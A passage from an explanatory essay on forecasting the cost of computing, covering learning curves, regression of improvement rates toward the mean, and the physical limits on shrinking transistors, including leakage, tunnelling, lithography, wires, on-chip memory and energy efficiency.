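which is too high whenever h is positive. The obvious remedy is to include a time trend as well as production, but the two usually rise together, so the data can hardly tell them apart. When Jovanovic and Rousseau added a time trend, the learning effect for computers was no longer statistically significant. Nagy and colleagues tested a formula of Nordhaus's that combines the two, and it fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from their comparison.

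If Nordhaus is right, slower growth in output would affect the fall in costs less than Wright's law implies. A study of military production in the Second World War, led by Lafond and cited by Singh and colleagues, found that growing experience and a time trend contributed about equally to falling costs. If the same were true of transistors, halving the log growth of output would reduce the annual fall in cost from 39% to 31%, rather than to 22% as under Wright's law. Wartime factories are a distant comparison, though, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the two contributions for chips.

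### How much of the fast rate was luck

Farmer and Lafond treat the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. Each year the log of the cost changes by a fixed amount, the underlying rate, plus a random shock with standard deviation K. To forecast τ years ahead, they average the last m yearly changes and extend that average from the latest cost. If they knew K, the variance of the forecast error would be

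K² × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

The τ term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The τ² ÷ m term comes from misjudging the underlying rate. An average of m yearly changes has a variance of K² ÷ m, and any error in that average affects every year of the forecast.

A ten-year forecast for transistors has a standard error of 0.86 in logs. The 38 years of data contain 37 yearly changes, so the bracket is 10 + 100 ÷ 37, or 12.7, and the standard error is 0.24 × √12.7. The central forecast is that transistors will become 148 times cheaper, with a one-standard-error range of roughly 60 to 350 times. If the log rate halved for the whole decade, they would become only 12 times cheaper. That is nearly three standard errors from the forecast, so it would be strong evidence that the underlying rate had changed. Most of the error comes from future shocks, because 38 years are enough to measure the past rate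 quite well. With only five yearly changes, the τ² ÷ m term, which reflects uncertainty about the past rate, would be 20 instead of 2.7.

The error in the measured rate also determines how much that rate should regress. Suppose that underlying rates differ between technologies with a variance of V. The best estimate for one technology is then a weighted average of its own measured rate and the mean rate of all technologies. The weight on its own rate is

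weight = V ÷ (V + K² ÷ T)

where T is the number of years of data. A technology with a long, steady record keeps most of its own rate, while one with a short or erratic record moves a long way towards the mean.

In Farmer and Lafond's figures, the 53 rates have a mean of −0.11 and a variance of about 0.024. Measurement noise, the average of K² ÷ T, accounts for just under 0.002 of that, which leaves a V of about 0.022. For transistors, K² ÷ T is 0.24² ÷ 38, or 0.0015. The weight is therefore 0.022 ÷ 0.0235, or 0.94. The same calculation for the other fast technologies gives:

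| Technology | Years of data | Weight on its own rate | Measured fall per year | Expected fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 0.94 | 39% | 38% |
| Transistors, with only five years of data | 5 | 0.66 | 39% | 31% |
| DRAM | 37 | 0.85 | 36% | 33% |
| Hard disks | 20 | 0.81 | 44% | 39% |
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 0.29 | 57% | 28% |

Luck matters a great deal for DNA sequencing, which has a short and very erratic record, but for transistors it accounts for about one percentage point. The measured slowdown in computing was far larger, too large for regression to the mean in this narrow sense to explain. In Coyle and Hampton's figures, for example, the annual fall in the cost of computing on a CPU roughly halved after 2005.

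The result still holds if the noise is larger than the formula assumes. Farmer and Lafond found that good years tend to follow good years, so each additional year of data adds less information than it would if the shocks were independent. Using the correlation that best matches their forecast errors lowers the weight for transistors to about 0.88 with 38 years of data and 0.5 with five. Replacing the volatility of transistors with the higher volatility predicted from their rate of improvement gives a weight of 0.84.

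The choice of comparison group makes more difference. V is large mainly because five of the 53 technologies improved so fast. Without them, the mean rate is −0.06 and V is only about 0.0004. The weight for transistors then drops to about 0.2, and the expected fall in cost is about 15% a year. This calculation treats computing as an ordinary technology that had a long lucky streak. That isn't believable, because the measured rate for transistors would be about ten standard deviations from the group's mean. It is more likely that transistors did improve faster than chemicals do.

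A broader survey also makes computing look less exceptional. Singh and colleagues divided US patents into 1,757 fields of technology and estimated how fast each one improves. They relied on an earlier finding that the patents of fast-improving technologies tend to be central in the citation network. Their estimates run from 1.9% a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 228.8%, for software that manages client-server networks. The fastest fields are mostly software. The number of transistors per dollar grew by about 65% a year, which would fall well within this range. However, the estimates are indirect, and the researchers calibrated their method on only 30 technologies with measured rates. They also assumed that each technology improves at a constant rate, so their figures can't show whether fast rates last.

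### Whether the underlying rate changes

If luck explains so little, the regression argument works only if the underlying rate tends to fall. Hard disks are the clearest example of a fast trend that ended. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* describes how the cost of a gigabyte fell exponentially for about thirty years, until floods in Thailand destroyed some hard-disk factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while and then stayed comparatively flat. Some companies that had planned on ever cheaper storage struggled to offer services at the prices they had expected.

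In Farmer and Lafond's model, a one-off shock like the floods raises the cost but doesn't change how fast it falls afterwards. Prices should have started falling again at about 40% a year from their new, higher level. If volatility stayed as it was in their data, three flat years would leave the price nearly three standard errors above a forecast made just before the floods, which points to a change in the underlying rate. Muehlhauser and Rieber's data cover only the first few years after the floods, so they can't show whether the change was permanent. A disaster is also weak support for the regression argument, because it could just as easily have hit a slow-improving technology.

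Growth in the capacity of DRAM memory chips slowed in stages. Muehlhauser and Rieber quote a computer architecture textbook by Hennessy and Patterson, which says that capacity quadrupled every three years, or grew 59% a year, for two decades. From 1998 it doubled only every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled just once, which is 19% a year. The textbook attributes the first slowdown to manufacturing challenges. Memory-chip prices also began to fall more slowly, though later. Muehlhauser and Rieber found that instructions per second per dollar were still growing exponentially in the same period, so different parts of the same computer slowed at different times.

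A flat stretch can also be temporary. Many accounts of technology describe an S-curve, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off as it approaches a limit. Singh and colleagues argue that short stretches of a noisy exponential trend can look like S-curves without indicating a lasting limit. One of their examples comes from Rebecca Henderson's study of the machines that align the optical patterns used to print circuits on chips. The machines' performance had seemed to level off, but the flattening did not last.

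Under Wright's law, the underlying rate of improvement could fall because output grows more slowly or because producers learn less from each doubling of output. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that computer prices fell faster after 1990, and that most of the acceleration came from faster growth in output, while the relationship between output and price stayed roughly the same. This suggests that learning rates may be steadier than yearly rates of improvement, but it is a single speed-up in one industry, and here too it is hard to separate the effects of learning from those of time.

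The same paper shows the danger of projecting an exceptional rate far ahead. Jovanovic and Rousseau used their fitted model to predict that consumption would grow much faster in the coming decades than it had in the twentieth century. Their best fit implied long-run productivity growth of 7.6% a year, but US productivity has since grown far more slowly.

Computing's history is also evidence against a permanently fixed rate of improvement. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* reports that, over a long enough span, improvement appears to have been faster than exponential, so the yearly rate must once have been lower. A rate that rose could presumably fall again. But this history gives no particular reason to expect a fall, because a rising trend is the opposite of a return to the average.

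National economic growth is a case in which exceptional rates do fall back. Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers argued in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014) that a country's growth in one decade is a poor guide to its growth in the next. They expected the rapid growth of China and India to slow towards the world average, as earlier booms had tended to do. They also pointed out that booms often end abruptly, which is similar to what happened with hard disks. But national growth rates vary widely from decade to decade compared with the lasting differences between countries, so the shrinkage formula gives a country's own record a low weight. Transistors have a weight of 0.94 because they kept an exceptional pace for almost four decades. The growth of countries therefore shows that regression can be strong, but is weak evidence of how strong it should be for computing.

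Forecasting from regression to the mean requires knowing how quickly fast technologies lose their lead. Suppose that half of the gap between a technology's rate and the average closes every ten years. The expected annual log change in transistor cost would then go from −0.48 to −0.29 after a decade, so the annual fall in cost would slow from 38% to 25%. Nobody has measured this half-life directly. But if rates changed that quickly, old data would mislead forecasters, and they would do better to ignore data beyond a certain age.

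### How well past trends have held

Farmer and Lafond tested almost exactly this by hindcasting, which means using only the data up to some past date to forecast later years whose outcomes are already known. They made every forecast the data allowed from a base of five yearly changes, 6,391 in all, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the formula predicts, once they allowed for good years tending to follow good years.

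They then repeated the test with longer stretches of past data. The errors kept shrinking as the stretch grew to 16 yearly changes, roughly as they would if each technology's rate were constant. The pattern was similar with up to 35 yearly changes, although only five technologies had records that long. Trends sometimes broke, but not sharply or often enough to spoil the forecasts. This is the best evidence against a strong tendency for rates to fall back.

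Technologies tended to improve slightly less than forecast, with statistical evidence of this bias in forecasts more than 11 years ahead. Farmer and Lafond treat the finding cautiously because fewer technologies have records long enough to test such forecasts. It fits a weak tendency for rates of improvement to decline as technologies age, whether they improve quickly or slowly.

Forecasts have also erred in the opposite direction. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of forecasting methods, describes a comparison of expert judgement with forecasts based on Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies. All the methods tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall. The review also describes a test in which researchers fitted an exponential trend to the number of transistors in CPUs from 1970 to 2014. Every count from 2014 to 2018 fell within the predicted range.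 The test covered a short period and only transistor counts, so it provides no direct evidence about price-performance.

These hindcasts are weaker evidence about computing than the number of forecasts suggests. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies using their whole records, including the years they then forecast. A technology that improved quickly and then stalled or reversed was less likely to pass the significance test. Nuclear power, whose cost rose over the period, is among the 13 they left out. A forecaster in the past would not have known which technologies to exclude. The selection therefore makes improvement look more persistent, but it can't be the whole explanation, since most of the 53 passed easily.

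The mix of technologies matters too. The number of possible forecasts increases roughly with the square of a record's length, and the longest record, at 79 years, is for American milk. By my count from the record lengths,

 milk supplies about a fifth of the 6,391 forecasts, and the four kinds of hardware together supply about a sixth. Farmer and Lafond checked that giving every technology equal weight made no qualitative difference, but computing then counts for even less. They also divided each error by the technology's own volatility before pooling them. A forecast for DRAM can therefore miss by a much larger factor than a forecast for milk and still count as equally good.

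The records also contain few examples of a long boom in production that tails off, which is what the regression argument predicts for computing. Nagy and colleagues note that annual production of the technologies in their database rarely decreased significantly. Lafond and colleagues found that cumulative production usually grew so smoothly that Wright's law and a plain exponential trend gave nearly the same forecasts. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though they gave it the true figures for future production. If output growth had slowed sharply in many of these industries, the two forecasts would have diverged, and the comparison would have shown which was more accurate.

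Finally, the hardware records probably stop too early to include most of the slowdown. The published sources that Farmer and Lafond list for the Santa Fe database all date from 2009 or earlier. Their transistor rate of −0.50 therefore describes the decades when shrinking transistors worked well, and their hindcasts could not cover the years after 2010, when Intel's list prices almost stopped falling, or after 2011, when hard-disk prices were flat.

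## What stops transistors from shrinking

The physics of small transistors gives stronger grounds for expecting a lasting slowdown in computing than the records of other technologies, which give only weak ones. Several separate effects make small transistors harder to build or less worth building, and some limit chips much sooner than others. Voltage has limited chips since about 2005, while conventional circuits are still a factor of hundreds away from their energy limits.

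### How a transistor switches

A field-effect transistor, the kind in nearly all chips, has a source, a drain and a strip of silicon between them called the channel. A thin insulator separates the channel from a third terminal, the gate. *The future transistors* (Cao, Bu and colleagues, 2023) compares the device to a tap, with the gate as the knob that controls the current flowing from source to drain.

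The gate's voltage sets the height of an energy barrier in the channel. At low voltage the barrier is high and few electrons cross it, so the transistor is off. Above a threshold voltage the barrier is low enough for a large current to flow. Chips use CMOS circuits, which pair transistors of opposite types so that one of each pair is off whenever the circuit is not switching. Because a small current still leaks through the transistors that are off, the circuit uses some power even when it is not switching.

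In fact some current always leaks, because heat gives a few electrons enough energy to get over the barrier. Their number falls exponentially as the barrier rises, so

current when off = current at threshold × 10^(−V ÷ S)

where V is the threshold voltage and S, the subthreshold swing, is the change in gate voltage that changes the current tenfold. The lowest possible S is ln(10) × kT ÷ q, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and q the charge of an electron. At room temperature that is about 60 millivolts (mV). A transistor with a threshold of 300 mV then leaks at best a hundred-thousandth of its threshold current. Nothing in the expression for the lowest S depends on the transistor's size.

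### Voltage and heat

Dennard scaling requires the threshold voltage, like every other voltage, to fall by 30% at each node. Lowering it from 300 mV to 210 mV makes the transistor leak about 32 times as much. After a second node, it leaks about 350 times as much as it did at 300 mV.

Dennard and colleagues saw in 1974 that cooling would solve this, since S is proportional to temperature. But their fivefold shrink would have required cooling the chip to about −213 °C, and electrons move more easily in cold silicon, which disrupts the other scaling rules. They concluded that designers of room-temperature chips had to accept the leakage.

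For a long time, chip makers had room to lower the supply voltage. According to Horowitz and colleagues, they held it at 5 V until the mid-1990s, then lowered it in step with feature size until the 130 nm node, where it was around 1.3 V. After that it fell slowly, if at all. A lower supply voltage saves energy on every switch, but it slows the transistor unless the threshold voltage also falls, and a lower threshold increases leakage. Total power is lowest when leakage is about 30% of switching power. Designers of fast chips therefore deliberately let leakage grow, up to the point where more of it would have used more power than it saved.

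*A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) placed that point at the 90 nm node, with a supply voltage of 1 to 1.2 V. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) put the supply voltage of current chips at roughly 0.7 V. If the voltage had fallen by 30% at each of the eight or so nodes in between, it would have been about 0.06 V.

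A circuit's switching power is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance, V the supply voltage and f the clock rate. Suppose a new process node shrinks every dimension by 30% while the voltage stays fixed. Capacitance falls by 30% and the clock can run about 40% faster. At that speed each circuit uses the same power as before, but twice as many fit in the same area, so the heat per square centimetre doubles. Even if the clock rate stays the same, the heat per square centimetre rises by about 40%.

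Unless cooling improves, some of the chip must then stay idle. At a fixed clock rate and voltage, about 71% of the circuits could switch at full rate after one node, 50% after two and 35% after three. Engineers call the rest dark silicon, though it need not be switched off. Designers can instead run the whole chip more slowly, fill the area with memory, which switches less often than logic, or add specialised circuits that work only part of the time.

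Instead of turning to more cores, chip makers could have invested in elaborate cooling such as liquid nitrogen, as Conte, DeBenedictis and colleagues (2019), in *Thermodynamic Computing*, point out. (Liquid nitrogen would also have cut the swing to about 15 mV.)

After Dennard scaling failed, new nodes still improved chips, but by less than before. Dennard, Cai and Kumar calculated that a modest cut in voltage would let a chip carry four times as many processors at the 32 nm node as at 65 nm, each about 32% faster, with no increase in total power. That is 5.3 times the throughput, compared with eight times under ideal scaling. They assumed that engineers could control variation between transistors, which has been hard.

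### Gate length and tunnelling

As the gate gets shorter, the source and drain come closer to the middle of the channel and start to influence the barrier themselves. Cao and colleagues describe this as a contest between capacitances. Below the threshold, their formula amounts to

S = 60 mV × (1 + other capacitances ÷ gate capacitance)

If the other capacitances add up to half the gate's, S, the change in gate voltage needed to change the current tenfold, rises to 90 mV. Lowering the gate voltage from a threshold of 300 mV to zero then reduces the current only about 2,200-fold, compared with 100,000-fold for an ideal gate. The drain voltage also lowers the barrier directly, which increases the leakage further.

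The traditional remedy was to thin the insulator, which increases the gate's capacitance. The insulator was 100 nm thick in the conventional transistor that Dennard and colleagues started from in 1974, and 1.15 nm, a few atoms across, in the design that Dennard, Cai and Kumar studied in 2006. At that thickness electrons tunnel through the insulator, a quantum effect in which a particle has some chance of appearing on the far side of a barrier it lacks the energy to get over. Intel avoided the problem in 2007 by using "high-k" insulators, materials that give the same capacitance in a thicker layer.

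Electrons can also tunnel from source to drain, straight through the barrier that is supposed to hold them back. For a simple rectangular barrier, the chance of this is about

e^(−2L × √(2mE) ÷ ħ)

where L is the barrier's length, E its height above the electron's energy, m the electron's effective mass in silicon and ħ the reduced Planck constant. With a barrier of 0.3 electronvolts and a textbook value for m (0.19 times the mass of a free electron), the chance rises about elevenfold for every nanometre that the barrier shortens. At 10 nm, far more electrons go over the barrier than through it. The two flows are about equal at 5 nm, and below that tunnelling takes over. A designer can't fix this by adjusting the threshold a little, because the leakage depends so steeply on length.

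A common estimate puts the minimum channel length at 1.2 nm. *Fundamental constraints for the length of the MOSFET conduction channel* (2020) argues that this is much too low, because real barriers are rounded and the drain voltage thins them, so tunnelling matters at longer channel lengths. In the simulations in *Shrinking limits of silicon MOSFET's*, tunnelling could dominate in some conditions even at around 10 nm.

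Published estimates of how small transistors can get vary widely. In 1997, *Nanoscale Field-Effect Transistors* put the shortest workable channel at about 10 nm for logic and 4 nm for memory cells. Asterisk magazine cites an estimate of 4 to 5 nm, below which heat alone would flip a silicon switch at random. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* surveyed the literature and arrived at a range of about 0.7 to 3 nm. Its model applies that range to "process size", the number in a node's name. Since the 22 nm node, that number has been smaller than any real dimension of the transistor, so the range is a poor guide to how short a gate can be.

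The best evidence comes from actual devices. Semiconductor Digest reports that Intel researchers showed silicon transistors with 6 nm gates in 2024. The 10 nm limit from 1997 therefore looks too pessimistic, but 6 nm is only slightly above the length at which tunnelling dominates.

Shortening the gate also saves little space. According to SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, the distance from one gate to the next is the gate length plus the widths of a metal contact and two insulating spacers. In Intel's device that distance was 45 nm, of which the gate took up 6 nm and the contact and spacers 39 nm. With the same contact and spacers, a 12 nm gate would have needed 51 nm, so halving the gate length saves only 12%. Shrinking the contacts and spacers would save more space, but narrower contacts have more resistance and thinner spacers have more capacitance, and Cao and colleagues warn that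 both undermine the benefits of shrinking. Further shrinking could therefore stop being worthwhile before tunnelling makes it impossible.

### Variation between transistors

Manufacturers traditionally set the threshold by doping the channel, or adding a small number of impurity atoms to the silicon. At a typical concentration of one impurity per 1,000 cubic nanometres, a channel measuring 100 by 100 by 50 nm contains about 500 of them. The number varies by chance, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average, which here is 22 atoms, or 4%. A channel of 20 by 20 by 10 nm contains an average of four, with a standard deviation of two, or 50%. At that size, transistors with identical designs have noticeably different thresholds.

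*A Compact Model of Silicon-Based Nanowire Field Effect Transistor for Circuit Simulation* (2014) puts the resulting shifts at about 15 to 30 mV. Even shifts this small raise total leakage, because leakage depends exponentially on the threshold and the leakiest transistors therefore add more to the total than the least leaky ones take away. If thresholds vary with a standard deviation of 30 mV and S is 60 mV, the average leakage is nearly twice that of a transistor with the average threshold.

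Designers also have to leave a margin for the slowest transistors. In 2006, according to Dennard, Cai and Kumar, manufacturing differences caused a tenfold spread in leakage, equivalent to a spread of about 100 mV in threshold voltage. They calculated that a chip without that spread could do the same work at the same speed using half the energy.

Manufacturers dealt with much of the doping problem by leaving short channels undoped and setting the threshold voltage in other ways, such as the choice of gate metal. Transistors still vary in other respects, including the length and thickness of the channel and the grain of the gate metal. A silicon channel 3 nm thick has about 22 layers of atoms, so one extra or missing layer changes its thickness by about 4.5%.

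### Printing smaller features

Factories print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask, or reflecting it off one, onto a light-sensitive coating called photoresist. The smallest line that a single exposure can print in a dense pattern is

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next, so the half-pitch is the width of a line when lines and gaps are equally wide. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor k depends on the process, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced printing machines, gives 0.25 as its physical minimum.

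Those machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. At a k of 0.3, the formula gives:

| Numerical aperture | Half-pitch at k = 0.3 | Half-pitch at k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 12.3 nm | 10.2 nm |
| 0.55 | 7.4 nm | 6.1 nm |

Experiments with the larger aperture have come close to these figures. imec, a Belgian research centre that works with ASML, reports in *High NA EUV lithography* that it printed lines 8 nm wide in photoresist in 2024, which corresponds to a k of 0.33. Etching the pattern and filling it with metal is harder. In 2025 imec made metal lines at pitches of 20 and 18 nm, or 10 and 9 nm per line.

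The formula gives the limit for a single exposure. A factory can print finer patterns by splitting them across several masks and exposing the wafer once for each, so resolution depends partly on how many steps the manufacturer will pay for. Imec estimates that the finest metal layers of coming nodes would take three or four masks with the 0.33 aperture, but only one with the 0.55 aperture.

Random defects are a harder problem, and more masks do not remove them. A photon of 13.5 nm light has about 14 times the energy of one of the 193 nm light that factories used before, so the same dose contains a fourteenth as many photons. A dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre delivers about 20 photons per square nanometre, or 1,300 in a square 8 nm wide. If the photoresist absorbs a fifth of them, the number absorbed varies by about 6% from one square to the next by chance. The molecules of the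 photoresist add more randomness. In a pattern with billions of features, some will receive far too little light or far too much.

In *EUV lithography sailing along the stochastic cliffs* (2019), imec reports that the chance of failure stays low over a range of widths and then rises almost exponentially, at a "cliff". Stray bridges form between lines if the gaps are too narrow, and the lines break if the gaps are too wide. As features shrink and patterns become denser, these two cliffs move closer together. In imec's experiments, a higher exposure dose pushed back the cliff for bridges but not the one for broken lines. In one case, bridges persisted at every width, and imec could not explain why.

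The dose needed to hold photon noise constant rises with the inverse cube of the pitch, according to SemiWiki's *Stochastic Effects Blur the Resolution Limit of EUV Lithography*. This is because the number of photons a feature absorbs depends on its area and on the thickness of the photoresist, which has to shrink along with the pattern. Halving the pitch therefore takes eight times the dose, which makes each exposure longer. SemiWiki calculates that if a factory could only double the dose it used at a pitch of 50 nm, its practical limit would be 40 nm.

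imec's lines at less than half that pitch show that such a limit can move. Better photoresists help, and so does the sharper image from the larger aperture, which let imec print one pattern of holes with about 60% less dose. But imec's tests of its 20 nm lines still found random breaks and bridges that lowered the yield.

Chen's *Explaining ppm-level Stochastic Defectivity in a 3nm Via EUV Lithography Process* cites a measured failure rate of around one per million for vias, the vertical connections between layers of wiring, at a 40 nm pitch. At that rate, a layer with a billion vias would have about a thousand bad ones. Manufacturers sell working chips of this class in large numbers, so fatal defects in production must be much rarer. But the measured rate is many orders of magnitude higher than simple estimates of photon and electron noise predict, which suggests that engineers do not yet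 fully understand these failures.

### Wires

Transistors get faster as they shrink, but wires do not. When a wire becomes 30% shorter, narrower and thinner, its resistance rises by about 40% and its capacitance falls by 30%, so a signal takes as long to travel along it as before. If the wire still has to cross the whole chip, its resistance doubles at each node while its capacitance hardly changes, so its delay doubles. Conte and colleagues say wires began to limit speed in the mid-1990s. Designers hid much of the delay by having processors execute several instructions at once, and they used thicker wires for long connections.

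The resistivity of the metal itself also rises in very narrow wires. Electrons in copper travel about 40 nm on average before they scatter, and in a wire narrower than that they also keep hitting the sides. Dennard, Cai and Kumar expected this to matter only after several more generations, which have since passed. Imec's narrowest lines, at 9 nm, are made of ruthenium, which is less affected than copper.

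Wires also account for much of the energy that a chip uses, and shrinking the transistors does little to reduce it. Ho and colleagues found that the capacitance of on-chip wiring stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. They cite a 2004 estimate that wires used roughly half of a processor's switching power, and think the share has probably grown. By their figures, sending one bit across a chip takes about 600 femtojoules, four times as much energy as a 16-bit arithmetic operation.

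### On-chip memory

Processors keep the data they need most often in static memory (SRAM) on the chip. A standard SRAM cell has six transistors. Four of them form two circuits that keep each other in opposite states, one storing a 1 and the other a 0, and the other two transistors connect the cell to the outside. If the two halves of the cell don't match closely enough, reading the cell can change the value it stores.

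Variation between transistors hurts memory more than logic. Dayo, Liu and colleagues point out in *The Future of Memory* (2025) that each stage of a logic circuit restores the signal to a clean 0 or 1, so small mismatches do not build up, while a memory cell depends on its two halves matching. A 50-megabyte memory has 400 million cells, and without spares or error correction every one has to work, including those nearly six standard deviations from the average. Memory also makes it harder to save power, because lowering the voltage shrinks the cells' margin for error.

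SRAM cells have barely shrunk since the 7 nm node, according to *Towards Memory Specialization* (Dayo et al., 2025). If memory takes up 40% of a chip and does not shrink, a new node that halves the area of the rest makes the chip 30% smaller instead of 50%. The next such node shrinks the chip by only 21%, because memory now takes up more than half of it. Dayo and colleagues add that SRAM's cost per byte has stopped falling and that they see no plan that would reduce it much within five years.

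*A Process-Aware Hybrid Si/IGO Monolithic-3D 6T SRAM with BEOL Pass-Gates* (Wang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) proposes getting round this by moving a memory cell's two connecting transistors into the wiring layers above the silicon. This makes a 2 nm-class cell 25% smaller, which is half the reduction a single node used to bring, and the design has only been simulated so far.

### How much energy efficiency remains

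Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information must release at least kT × ln(2) of heat. At room temperature this is about 0.003 attojoules (an attojoule is a billionth of a billionth of a joule). Switching a logic gate today takes at least 100 attojoules, over 30,000 times as much.

No working computer could get near the Landauer bound, however, because heat would constantly flip its bits. The chance that thermal noise overcomes an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E ÷ kT), which is one half when E equals the bound. A chip with 100 billion transistors that each switch a billion times a second performs about 10^28 switches in three years. For the expected number of errors in that time to be no more than about one, E has to be 64 times kT, or 0.27 attojoules. That is nearly a hundred times the Landauer bound, but several hundred times less than gates use now.

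Ho and colleagues turned limits like these into an estimate for whole chips. They added the energy of transistors to that of wires:

energy per operation = N × Q + N × c × L × V²

Here N is the number of transistors that switch in each operation, Q the energy per switch, c the capacitance of wire per unit of length, L the length of wire per transistor and V the supply voltage. For N they took 30 to 3,000. The low end comes from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time, and the high end allows for control circuits and other overhead. They assumed that the other quantities could fall to somewhere in these ranges:

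| Quantity | Today | At the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 100 attojoules or more | 0.03–1 attojoule |
| Wire capacitance | 2 pF per cm | 0.2–2 pF per cm |
| Wire per transistor | about 240 nm | 12.5–190 nm |
| Supply voltage | about 0.7 V | 0.1–0.6 V |

Random draws from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. After adjusting for precision, that is about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023. The range within one standard deviation is about 40 to 1,000 times. The efficiency of graphics chips had been doubling every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 200-fold gain would take about two decades.

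The voltage matters most for the wires because their energy use depends on its square, so they use 36 times as much energy at 0.6 V as at 0.1 V. In theory, a transistor can switch at 36 mV. But with a swing of 60 mV per tenfold change in current, its current would differ only fourfold between on and off, and Ho and colleagues doubt that complex circuits could work reliably with such a small difference. Other researchers they cite put the practical minimum at 0.2 or even 0.5 V. The swing that ended Dennard scaling therefore also limits how efficient chips can eventually become.

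The estimate is optimistic in one respect, because it counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit and leaves out traffic to and from memory. It also applies only to conventional digital chips that turn the energy of each switch into heat. Reversible circuits could in principle do better by recovering some of that energy, but they would require very different designs.

A limit on energy efficiency eventually limits price-performance. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If hardware became ten times cheaper but no more efficient, electricity would cost as much as the chip. Further cuts in manufacturing costs could then at most halve the cost of a calculation.

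### What new transistor shapes change

Since 2011 manufacturers have kept control of short channels by changing the transistor's shape. In a fin transistor, which Intel introduced at its 22 nm node, the channel is a thin upright wall with the gate on three sides. In a nanosheet transistor, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets, each surrounded by the gate. Both designs give the gate more control over the channel relative to the source and drain, which brings S back towards 60 mV and permits a shorter gate. They also work without doping in the channel.

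Fin transistors greatly reduced leakage. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion flat transistors of an older type would leak 520 watts, while the same number of low-leakage fin transistors would leak about a hundredth of a watt. Fast chips leak more than that because their designers give up some of the reduction to lower the threshold voltage, which makes the transistors switch faster.

Channels can only be made so thin before they work less well. Intel's 6 nm gates needed sheets about 3 nm thick, and the journalist Dave Lammers reports that in thinner sheets electrons scattered off the surfaces and moved less easily. Materials that form sheets a few atoms thick avoid much of this problem. *Two dimensional semiconducting materials for ultimately scaled transistors* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes laboratory devices with gates shorter than 1 nm, but such devices don't show that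 billions of these transistors can be made on one chip.

Fins and nanosheets both need at least 60 mV for each tenfold change in current, because electrons still need thermal energy to cross the barrier. This helps explain why their gains are modest by historical standards. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker, reported that its first nanosheet process was about 15% faster than the preceding fin process at the same power, or used 24% to 35% less power. Under Dennard scaling, each new node increased speed by 40% and halved the power of each transistor at the same time.

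Stacking one transistor of a CMOS pair on top of the other could at best halve the pair's footprint, without making either transistor smaller. Lammers reports that TSMC has built a working two-transistor circuit this way. Stacking could also shrink memory cells, but it puts twice as many heat sources in each square millimetre and does not reduce the resistance of narrow wires.

### Which limits come first

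Any ranking involves some judgement, because most of these limits raise the cost of going further well before they make it impossible. In rough order of how soon they bind:

| Limit | How close it is | Fins and nanosheets | Stacked transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage and heat | Binding since about 2005 | Relax it slightly | Make it worse |
| On-chip memory | Binding since about the 7 nm node | Help little | Could help |
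| Wires | Binding, and worse at each node | No effect | Little effect |
| Random printing defects | Binding in the finest layers | No effect | Reduce the need for finer lines |
| Gate length | 6 nm in the laboratory; tunnelling takes over near 5 nm | Relax it most | No effect |
| Optical resolution | About 6 nm per line and exposure | No effect | Reduce the need for finer lines |
| Energy per operation | Roughly 200-fold away in 2023 | Help towards it | Little effect |

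The table has no separate row for variation because variation limits shrinking mainly through its effects on memory and voltage. Gate length ranks fairly low in the table, although popular accounts of the end of Moore's law often start with it. The industry's roadmap projects that gates in products will stop shrinking at 12 to 14 nm, about twice the gate length of Intel's laboratory device, so manufacturers will probably stop shortening gates before tunnelling forces them to.

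Tahir Ghani, who works on transistors at Intel, argues in a talk summarised by SemiWiki that over the past twenty years engineers have overcome several limits that seemed insurmountable, including limits to size and to lower voltage. His claim is supported by the new material that reduced leakage through the gate insulator and the new transistor shapes that improved gate control. The evidence on voltage is much weaker, since it has fallen by only about a third since the 90 nm node. Lowering it much further without losing speed or increasing leakage would require a switch that does not depend on heat to carry electrons over an energy barrier, and no manufacturer has yet put one into mass-produced processors.

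## The case that computing keeps getting cheaper

Despite these limits, computing has kept getting cheaper on the chips that run artificial intelligence. Most of an AI model's running time goes to multiplying large tables of numbers, work that a chip can split among thousands of small arithmetic units. Accelerators, chips specialised for this work, can therefore use extra transistors more easily than a processor running an ordinary program. People who expect price-performance to keep growing quickly rely mainly on these chips' record. Some also argue that computing has moved from one technology to the next for more than a century, and that each move kept the trend going.

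### GPUs from 2006 to 2021

In 2022 Epoch AI merged two older datasets into a list of 470 GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021, and fitted an exponential trend to the GPUs' 32-bit operations per second per dollar. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. At that rate it grows 33% a year, or tenfold in 8.2 years. AI Impacts estimated slower growth, at tenfold in 10 to 16 years.

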